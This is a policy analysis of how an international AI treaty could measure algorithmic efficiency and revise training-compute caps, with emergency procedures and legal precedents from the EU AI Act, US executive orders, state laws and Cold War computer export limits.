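After pre-training, developers improve a model through post-training, which is further training on examples, feedback and problems with checkable answers. Published efficiency estimates cover post-training poorly because companies rarely reveal how much compute it uses. Epoch AI cites 5- to 30-fold gains for individual post-training techniques, and about 10-fold for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. MIRI assumes post-training used less than a tenth of the pre-training compute for most models in its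 data, but names Grok 4 as an exception. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts post-training toward the cap, so its review body would have better figures.

A training cap normally doesn't cover inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. Under a cap, developers would want to train less and use more inference compute instead. If the tradeoff works equally well in reverse, using 10 times more inference compute could make up for a training run 10 to 100 times smaller.

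MIRI and Shah disagree about how much the cost of running a model matters. MIRI scores reasoning models at their highest effort and ignores the extra running cost. It argues that most dangerous tasks would still be cheap, citing a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replies that total cost no longer tracks training compute for reasoning models, and that running cost does matter on the hardest useful tasks. For a cap on dangerous capability, MIRI's choice seems safer, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The body would still have to fix the amount of inference compute in its tests, or it would mistake the effect of a longer time limit for an improvement in training.

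Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold if reviewers count only the student's compute, but the first student saves nothing if they also count the teacher's. Synthetic data, which an existing model generates to train a new one, raises the same difficulty.

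The cap and the efficiency estimate should count compute in the same way. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a student on the answers of an old model that was trained with 10^26 FLOP. A treaty that counts only the student's run would permit this, so the treaty body has to treat the benefit as an efficiency gain and lower the cap. A treaty that also counts the teacher's compute would prohibit the run, and including distilled models in the estimate would then tighten the cap twice for the same gain. Ho and colleagues try to exclude distilled models, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. MIRI includes them because existing models will help to train new ones whether or not anyone counts their contribution.

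Better training data accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. When a model learns from fewer tokens, the 2024 scaling-law study cannot separate the effect of a better algorithm from the effect of better text. Epoch AI thinks data may explain most of the gain. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2 (2019), and their designs do not look different enough to explain that gain.

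How much a new dataset appears to improve on an older one depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiments, models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection, did worse than models trained on the older dataset it was meant to improve on. The Pile contains scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, which probably help little with the simple English multiple-choice questions in their test. A review body concerned with cyberattacks or weapons would need tests in those fields, and might find a different rate of improvement in each.

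### What a cap does to the evidence

A cap would end most new evidence about large training runs. The Rosetta Stone method measures algorithmic progress among leading models, but after a cap takes effect, the leading models would all be old. Reviewers could still observe small runs reaching earlier levels of capability. They could not lawfully observe how a new technique performs at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, although a secret project might be using it at that scale.

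Small experiments can mislead reviewers if gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold on an easy target and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Reviewers who had tested it only on the smallest models would have set a cap more than forty times too high for runs at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues add that some techniques may hurt small models and help only large ones, so reviewers testing at small scale could reject them as useless.

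It remains uncertain how common such techniques are. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra compute had become more valuable since 2022–2023, as it should if new methods mainly help large runs. All the estimates showed an increase, but none was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that gains vary widely between techniques, from no training gain for one refinement to a 10- to 50-fold gain for the transformer at large scale.

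A cap might also slow progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that model, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, and the cap would need few cuts once the backlog of ideas had run out. But the paper adds that developers who faced a lasting limit might look for methods that suit small runs.

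*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests that research would continue. It lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for each original paper. About half would have fitted within the total compute used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute because they perform the same calculations more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a full training run.

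| Innovation | Compute used in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm, a technique for keeping training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 |

The caps that Barnett tested apply to all the compute a researcher uses over a period, which is much stricter than a limit on each model. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per model, a laboratory could repeat all the transformer paper's experiments 25,000 times before using as much compute as the cap allows for one training run.

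Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute research takes, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median for this group would reach 10^24 FLOP, and capping researchers' total compute at that level could begin to slow progress.

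The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Barnett counts innovations whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure their effects. The transformer took little compute to invent, yet Gundlach and colleagues credit it with about 72 per cent of the gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale. A compute cap would not have prevented its discovery but would have limited the gains from it.

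### The evidence that would remain

With the records that Scher and colleagues would require for monitored runs, reviewers could count post-training compute properly, identify distilled models, and calculate compute the same way every time. None of the published studies had such records for the leading commercial models. Errors in public compute figures pushed an early version of MIRI's estimate to 200 times a year before MIRI corrected them.

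But most of the original research would still fall below the monitoring threshold. The largest total in the table above is less than a tenth of 10^22 FLOP, and each total covers several runs. Governments that wanted to see new methods early would have to require disclosure from laboratories, not only for large training runs. They could require each laboratory to hand over its best current recipe and the experiments that led to it. The body needs the best recipe in existence, because a cap based on average methods would be too loose for anyone with better ones.

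Compelled disclosure would create a collection of the world's most efficient training methods, which would be useful to anyone planning a secret run. Companies would also object to sharing trade secrets with inspectors from rival countries. The requirement would reach only the laboratories that governments know about, and even those might hand over a weaker method than the one they use. Reviewers could detect this only if they had a better result to compare it with.

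The body could test the recipes it receives by training models of several sizes with the old and new methods, as Patel and Han did, and checking whether the advantage grows with scale. Small tests need little compute. The final runs for Patel and Han's grid of 49 combinations used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about two days under Scher and colleagues' hardware assumptions.

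Tuning is the larger expense. Every method has settings, such as how fast the model adjusts during training, and bad settings make a method look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long thought one standard training algorithm was far inferior for transformers, until a later study found that the right settings removed most of the difference. If reviewers tune the new method more carefully than the old one, they will exaggerate progress. Publishing the settings and letting each government's scientists repeat the work would make such errors easier to find.

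Reviewers also need a fixed reference. Before the cap takes effect, the body could store the base-year training code, data and test questions, and several models trained with about 10^24 FLOP. It would keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Each year it could give the best new models trained at the current cap the same tests, with the same limit on inference compute. If the new models beat the stored ones, the cap is too high.

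This test compares capability directly, so it avoids the dispute over whether efficiency grows by a factor of 3 or 60 a year. To turn the result into a new cap, reviewers could follow Al Ramiah and colleagues and look for the smallest recent training run that matches the stored models. The true efficiency gain could be larger than that run suggests, because developers may not yet have applied the best methods to a run of the right size.

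The body could use statistical monitoring to decide when to look more closely. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months. But their method raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration, so it could justify extra tests but not an automatic cut. It also tracks the most capable models, whose capabilities would hardly change under a working cap, so reviewers would have to track the most efficient small models instead.

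## Sudden efficiency gains and emergency revision

A fixed schedule cannot respond to an efficiency jump, and a review responds only after its next data date. How much this matters depends on how large past jumps were and how long outsiders took to recognise them.

### How abrupt past gains were

The transformer, published by Google researchers in 2017, is the clearest example of a sudden efficiency gain, but estimates of how large it was vary. Scher and colleagues quote a 7.2-fold gain from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whereas Gundlach and colleagues quote 60-fold from the same study. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments imply a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. If efficiency triples every year, the lowest estimate equals almost two years of progress and the highest about four.

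These measurements appeared seven or eight years after the invention, partly because the transformer's advantage grew with scale and became fully clear only as budgets rose. Under a cap, a similar discovery could have a more sudden effect. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is more than 10,000 times the compute used to train the original transformer, so developers could use a new method at large scale in their first full-sized run.

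Another gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the rule gave too little to data. Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction cuts the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four. The correction needed no new hardware or model design, so a developer could apply it to the next run. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the error partly to the small size of the original test models. They add that many developers never disclosed which rule they followed, so the actual saving is uncertain.

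The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent in one day, although DeepSeek had described V3's training a month earlier. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats both models as examples of the existing trend in efficiency. It also attributes V3's fairly small cluster of 2,048 chips to optimisation, and expects large training clusters to keep growing. A review body that reacted as investors did could have made an emergency cut to the cap in response to progress that its forecast already included.

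Reasoning models look more like a sudden gain. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it trained the model. DeepSeek published R1's method four months later. By Scher and colleagues' rounded figures, R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and its base model, V3, took about 3 × 10^24, so the extra training added roughly a third. Epoch AI estimates the gain from the first reasoning models at about tenfold. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that DeepSeek was the only developer to share detailed information about its reasoning models, and says that the paper's own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

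| Innovation | Estimated gain | Equivalent at threefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 7- to 77-fold | 1.8 to 4 years |
| Better balance of model size and data, 2022 | 2- to 4-fold | 8 to 15 months |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | about 10-fold | 2.1 years |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | on trend | no jump |

Three jumps in about eight years suggest that an agreement meant to last for decades would face several more. Trend estimates can hide such jumps. The formula Ho and colleagues fitted assumes a constant rate of progress, so it spreads any jump over many years. Versions that allowed other patterns of progress predicted the data almost as well.

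A burst of progress can also end. Ho and colleagues cite a study of linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, in which better software made solving problems more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, equivalent to about 2.7-fold a year. A later study found only a ninefold gain from about 2001 to 2020, or about 1.1-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the studies used different test problems. Even so, a schedule based on the earlier period would have been far too strict in the later one.

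### Whether AI is speeding up the research

AI systems that do AI research could turn occasional jumps in efficiency into a lasting acceleration. Scher and colleagues warn that such systems might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. They also note that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. However, a company can produce more code without finding better training methods. In addition, none of the efficiency rates in the previous section separates AI's contribution from that of human researchers.

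A cap might also weaken acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the measured progress in algorithms may come from growing compute budgets rather than new ideas. But Barnett found that many past innovations needed little hardware. A large number of AI researchers could therefore still make discoveries.

Drafters cannot derive a reliable rate of acceleration from this evidence to write into a schedule. A cap on training would leave existing research models in operation, so governments might have to control their use as well.

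### A tenfold jump in the running example

Suppose a developer finds a method that makes every training run ten times more efficient, on top of the threefold yearly trend. The discovery comes two years and three months after the base year, three months after the review body's data date. The review already under way therefore does not account for it, and the resulting cap of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP takes effect three months after the discovery. The next data date is at three years, so the first cap to reflect the jump takes effect at three and a half years, fifteen months after the discovery.

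The table compares drift under this yearly review with drift under a schedule that cuts the cap to a third on each anniversary, both without a safety margin.

| Time since base year | Moment | Drift under schedule | Drift under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years 3 months | Just before the jump | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 years 3 months | Just after the jump | 13 | 39 |
| 2 years 6 months | Just after the routine review takes effect | 17 | 17 |
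| 3 years | Just after the scheduled cut | 10 | 30 |
| 3 years 6 months | Just before the corrected cap | 17 | 52 |
| 3 years 6 months | Just after the corrected cap | 17 | 1.7 |
| 4 years | Just before the scheduled cut | 30 | 3 |
| 10 years | Just before the scheduled cut | 30 | 3 |

After the jump, the schedule stays ten times too loose for as long as it runs, even though it matches the trend perfectly. Review corrects the error after a fifteen-month delay. Until then it never does better than the schedule, and for nine of those months it allows more effective compute. The delay would be six months if the jump came just before a data date and eighteen if it came just after one. A full training run typically takes two to six months, so developers could finish several before the correction.

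The corrected cap would be 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in less than three days. A tenfold jump in efficiency therefore means the cap becomes too low for inspectors to enforce about two years earlier than it otherwise would.

### How long a treaty took to add Novichok agents

The fifteen-month delay assumes that governments approve a new cap within a month. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to add a known danger to its schedules, which list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not include.

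The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, changed the schedules in these steps:

| Date | Step | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Poisoning in Salisbury | 0 |
| October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding Novichok agents | 7 |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the proposal | 10 |
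| 27 November 2019 | The conference of member states adopts it, together with a Russian proposal | 21 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force | 27 |

Scher and colleagues note that the Convention required less approval for technical changes than for full amendments, and they suggest similar wording for an AI agreement. Even with this easier procedure, a change that had passed the vote took effect only 180 days after the official notification. If efficiency jumped tenfold and also tripled each year, a cap that was correct before the jump and took 27 months to change would drift by a factor of 118.

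Governments had less reason to hurry over Novichok agents, because the Convention already prohibited using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules listed it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar general rule barring states from permitting activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. A government could invoke this rule against a dangerous run below the cap, but others might dispute whether the rule covered that run, and a numerical cap is meant partly to avoid such disputes.

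### The thirty-day power

Scher and colleagues provide a faster procedure in Article III of their draft. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, may immediately change the training thresholds, the size limit on undeclared chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the executive council approves an extension, which any member can veto.

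The article does not state what happens to the cap if the council fails to approve the change. The natural reading is that the old cap returns. In the running example, the Director-General might cut the cap from 1.1 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. If one council member refused to extend the cut, the cap would rise tenfold after thirty days, even though the new method still existed. The draft also does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the order. Allowing this could make a temporary power permanent without the council's consent, while forbidding it would let a single refusal end the emergency protection.

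Drafters could change the default so that the lower cap stays until the council votes to raise it. One member's refusal would then preserve the cut. But a mistaken cut could last as long as one member found it useful, for example because it hurt a rival's companies more than its own.

Thirty days is also too short for some of the changes the article permits. When the agreement begins, states have 120 days to move chip clusters above the size limit into declared facilities. If the Director-General lowered that limit from sixteen H100s to eight and allowed the same 120 days, the order would lapse long before owners had to comply.

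The draft's controls on training methods reduce the danger from lawful runs. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the approved list, so they could not use a new method until the technical body added it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and after a tenfold efficiency gain, one of them could match a run that previously took 10^23 FLOP. The Director-General's first step should therefore be to lower the monitoring threshold to 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in about eighteen hours, so inspectors would have to supervise many small projects. Under an agreement without an approved list, any developer could use the new method right up to the cap, so cutting the cap would be more urgent.

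### Trigger and standard of proof

The phrase "security risk" gives the Director-General broad discretion. A numerical trigger would be easier to defend, but it has to exclude normal progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the cap when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than its predecessors, which happens all the time. An emergency trigger could instead compare a result with the trend. For example, the Director-General might act if a new run matched the stored reference models with a fifth of the compute the last review had predicted.

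A twofold trigger would produce many false alarms, because two ways of calculating a run's compute can differ by that much. If reviewers overestimated the old run's compute by a factor of two and underestimated the new run's by the same factor, a true gain of 2.5-fold would look like tenfold. They could reduce this risk by repeating both runs on their own hardware. Repeating a run of 10^23 FLOP takes about a week, which fits easily within thirty days, but careful tuning of both methods might take longer than that.

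The treaty could set a lower standard of proof for a temporary, thirty-day cut to the cap than for an extension. One credible result, accompanied by its training code, would be enough for the temporary cut. To extend it, the council would need an independent replication, which should cover more than one model size because a gain that grows with scale could look ordinary in a small run.

Reviewers also have to learn of the discovery. The draft would require each state to set up a secure channel for researchers to report accidental discoveries in restricted fields, and it would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Neither measure guarantees a prompt report, since a laboratory that finds a tenfold improvement has a strong reason to use it before reporting it.

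### Runs in progress and finished models

An emergency cut would take effect while some training runs were under way. A thirty-day halt would lengthen a two-month run by half, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training and could resume from the last one. Halting a run is therefore a reversible precaution. If further tests showed that the alarm was false, the developer would have lost time and the cost of idle chips, but little of the completed training.

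The order does not have to affect every run. The technical body would already hold the training code for monitored runs, so it could stop those that used the new method and let the rest continue. It could also use its separate power to pause runs. The draft does not limit these pauses to thirty days, but council members can veto them. If a discovery affected only a few projects, pausing their runs would be less disruptive than setting a new cap for everyone.

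Some efficiency gains mainly improve existing models. If a new post-training method were ten times more efficient, a developer could achieve with the 10^23 FLOP permitted for further training what had previously required 10^24. Lowering only the cap on new models would not prevent this, because anyone can download many of the older models. The Director-General would also have to reduce the limit on further training to 10^22 FLOP.

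Lowering the cap does not undo training that has already finished. A developer might complete a run with the new method a week before the emergency order, and the article on training gives the technical body no power to recall the model. The body could request and test a copy of any monitored model, but not one trained below the monitoring threshold. Drafters could allow a temporary ban on releasing or using models trained with the new method since its discovery. To enforce that ban, inspectors would have to monitor developers' use of chips for running models as well as training them.

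### What an emergency cut reveals

Every laboratory would learn from a sudden tenfold cut in the cap that a tenfold gain in training efficiency is possible. Even without a description of the method, other researchers would have more reason to look for it, and a secret project might prioritize the search. The Chemical Weapons Convention's new schedule entries for Novichok agents revealed more than a lower cap would, because they publicly described families of chemicals, while a cap is only a number.

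The Director-General could make every emergency cut the same size, say fivefold, so that outsiders could not infer the size of the gain. A fivefold cut would offset all but a factor of two of the tenfold jump, and the next ordinary review could correct the rest. The body might also announce the cut without giving a reason, or give confidential orders to the affected laboratories. But governments would then have to trust the decision without being able to examine the evidence, and false alarms would be harder to expose.

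Secrecy would be incomplete under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, so that both can verify compliance independently. The two countries with the most capacity to exploit a breakthrough would therefore learn about it first. The draft also allows the Director-General to release details to other states or the public if this may reduce the risk of human extinction. Disclosure would help other governments search for illegal use of the method, but it would also help anyone who wanted to copy it.

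### False alarms and safety margins

A false alarm delays legitimate work for a month or more, whereas a missed jump may permit a dangerous model. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, M the harm from ignoring a real jump and F the cost of an unnecessary cut. On average, an immediate cut does more good than harm if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If M is twenty times F, the Director-General should act once p exceeds about 5 per cent. But alarms this weak would often be wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reported a 38 per cent false-alarm rate in simulations without any acceleration. At that rate, if a real acceleration had a 10 per cent chance of occurring in a given period and monitoring detected 90 per cent of them, only about 21 per cent of alarms would be real.

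Unless the first evidence is unusually strong, waiting a week or two to repeat the test seems worthwhile, even though the formula still calls for the Director-General to cut the cap at once. The council would soon lose patience with a rule that produced four mistaken cuts for every justified one, and members might then veto a cut they ought to extend. If the repeat test confirmed 90 per cent of real jumps and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of false ones, the probability that a confirmed alarm was real would rise to about 83 per cent.

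A permanent safety margin protects against even unreported efficiency jumps, provided developers obey the cap. With a margin of 10, the cap at two and a half years would be 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^23, and a tenfold jump would raise drift no higher than ordinary growth would without a margin. But every developer would be held to the lower cap even in years without a jump, and the cap would become hard to enforce about two years earlier. A single tenfold jump would also use up the margin, leaving no protection against a second jump before the next review.

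A smaller margin, such as a factor of 4, would have covered the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data, but only part of the gain from reasoning models or the transformer. If efficiency jumped tenfold, that margin would reduce the peak drift under yearly review from 52 to 13. If the Director-General also made a tenfold emergency cut three months after the discovery, when the routine review took effect, drift would stay below 1.5 until the next review, provided the council extended the cut. Otherwise, drift would rise about tenfold when the cut expired.

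## Who can change compute thresholds under existing law

Both an emergency cut and a yearly review require somebody with the legal power to change the number. The European Union and several American governments have written compute thresholds into their rules and decided who may revise them. All of these are reporting thresholds, not caps, so we can learn from them how an amendment procedure works and how politicians treat it, but not how governments would behave if a new number made a company's next training run illegal. Older American export limits on powerful computers are a somewhat closer comparison to a cap, because officials could refuse a sale outright.

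### How the EU can amend its threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art.

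The European Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under a power the EU's legislature has delegated to it. The steps below come from the Commission's *Article 97* page.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Consult experts named by each member state | Commission | No limit |
| Adopt the act and notify both institutions | Commission | No limit for adoption; notification at once |
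| Object, or let the period run out | Parliament and Council | Three months, which either can extend by three |
| Entry into force | Automatic if neither objects | Earlier if both say they will not object |

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, cannot rewrite the act, but either can reject it and keep the old threshold. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. One government therefore cannot block a change, whereas under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues either the United States or China could.

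This speed would be tolerable for a compute cap. In the earlier review timetable, six months pass between the data date and the new cap. The Commission could adopt its act in the third month, and developers could treat the objection period as their notice, so the lag would still be six months. If Parliament or the Council took the extra three months, the lag would grow to nine. If efficiency tripled each year, the peak drift under yearly reviews would then rise from 5.2 to 6.8.

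The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke it at any time, with effect from the day after publication. Revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force, so the threshold would freeze at its current level. Freezing a reporting threshold would mainly bring more and more models under the rules, but a frozen cap would loosen every month. Opponents of a strict cap could therefore weaken it without the votes to raise it, if they had enough votes to revoke the power to lower it.

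### Which way the threshold can move

LawAI reads the power as allowing the Commission to raise or lower the threshold. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for an update, but does not state whether either should move the threshold up or down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting it. Any change therefore depends on the Commission's judgment of what the state of the art requires.

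The EU AI Act's definitions favour raising the compute threshold. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the leading developers advance. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 can stop counting as high-impact without becoming less capable. A cap meant to hold effective compute constant would need a standard fixed to a base year. A treaty that borrowed the EU's phrase "state of the art" could oblige its review body to raise the cap whenever a developer exceeded it.

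Lowering the threshold would also cover many older models. LawAI counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it wrote.

The Commission can also change which models cross the threshold without changing the number, by changing what counts as training compute. There is no agreed standard for this. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, according to LawAI, whereas the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10^24 on generating data for it. The model is below the threshold if only pre-training counts, but including data generation brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that the Act's term "cumulative compute" would benefit from clarification. The Commission can clarify it in guidelines, which do not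 go through the objection procedure. Similarly, if a treaty required a vote to change the cap but left the counting rules to officials, they could make the cap stricter or looser without a vote.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the scientific panel established by Article 68 of the AI Act. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on how to classify and evaluate those models. The Commission can change the threshold without their consent.

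The panel's formal power concerns individual models. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company. It needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

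An alert does not oblige anyone to act, but the Commission may investigate the model after informing the board of member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may also designate a model as a systemic risk, either after an alert about a concrete risk or on its own initiative, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. It can amend those criteria by delegated act. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model presents no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

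These case-by-case powers make some error in the EU threshold tolerable, but they are a poor substitute for revising a cap. A cap has to stop training runs before they start, but the panel needs facts about a particular model, and it usually gets them only after the developer has finished training.

### A long debate and no change by July 2026

The advice available to the Commission included the recommendation of 10^26 FLOP in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about AI risks, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the question separate from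 its wider simplification of the EU's digital laws.

In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of less urgent work, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and the rules would become enforceable in August.

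Parliament and the Council then amended the AI Act themselves through the Digital Omnibus on AI of 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It gave the Commission further powers to adopt delegated acts under Article 97 but did not change the compute threshold, which is still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July.

By then, a year had passed since the reports of French and German pressure, four times as long as the objection period. The Commission had not proposed a new figure, so Parliament and the Council had nothing to block. A treaty that sets a deadline for voting on a new figure but none for proposing one can allow the same delay.

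The EU's delay left the stricter rule in place, so companies had to do more paperwork. If the threshold had instead been a cap meant to hold effective compute constant, the same year of delay would have raised the effective compute it allowed threefold on the low estimate of efficiency growth and tenfold on Epoch AI's best guess.

### The American federal threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first government rule with a compute threshold. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen.

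Both figures were provisional. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could raise or lower the thresholds. Changes did not need a vote in Congress, and the order set no waiting period, although a formal regulation would normally have needed public notice and comment.

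Executive Order 14110 was on paper the most flexible arrangement, but its threshold and the power to revise it lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump took office. He revoked the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, by Executive Order 14148. LawAI describes the fate of the proposed rule as uncertain, since a further order told agencies to review everything done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind what conflicted with the new policy.

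The Commerce Department had issued another threshold a week before the change of government. Its AI Diffusion rule controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best model with publicly available weights. This exemption was an automatic adjustment that could only loosen the rule, because the control would have covered less each time a developer anywhere published the weights of a stronger model.

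This made sense for an export control, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. In a cap, it would let one developer outside the agreement raise the limit for everyone inside it. The exemption never took effect. The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

### California and New York

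California's legislature first tried to have a state agency set compute thresholds. Its bill SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that it had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The agency would have set both figures by regulation from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, also starts from 10^26 operations but gives officials less power. By 1 January 2027 and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can make the change, and the governor can veto it. An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would normally take effect in 2028 at the earliest.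 An urgency measure can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

New York's RAISE Act likewise has a figure of 10^26 operations in the statute, which the legislature can change by amending it.

Annual advice has some value even when nobody is bound to follow it, because it requires a public statement of how far a definition has fallen behind, and legislators who ignore it do so openly. For a cap, however, the year between advice and law would add to the time needed to measure efficiency. If measurement took six months, a cut would take effect eighteen months after the date of the data behind it. If efficiency tripled every year, the cap would be too high by a factor of 5.2 on the day the cut took effect.

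### Export limits on computer performance

The United States limited exports of powerful computers during the Cold War because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. By the 1990s officials rated each machine by its composite theoretical performance, a measure of speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell a machine above a certain level, which depended on the destination.

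In the early 1990s the government treated a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, and in 1994 it raised that level to 1,500. From January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed a licence for machines above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if civilian.

Companies had to judge for themselves which kind of buyer they had. After American firms sold computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences, Congress tightened the rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and gave officials ten days to object.

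The president could raise the notification level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The report had to address whether computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries, what military uses they might have, and how those uses would affect national security. Congress did not have to approve the increase. To stop it, Congress would have had to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

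The table gives the licence levels for third-tier countries, by the date of the announcement.

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

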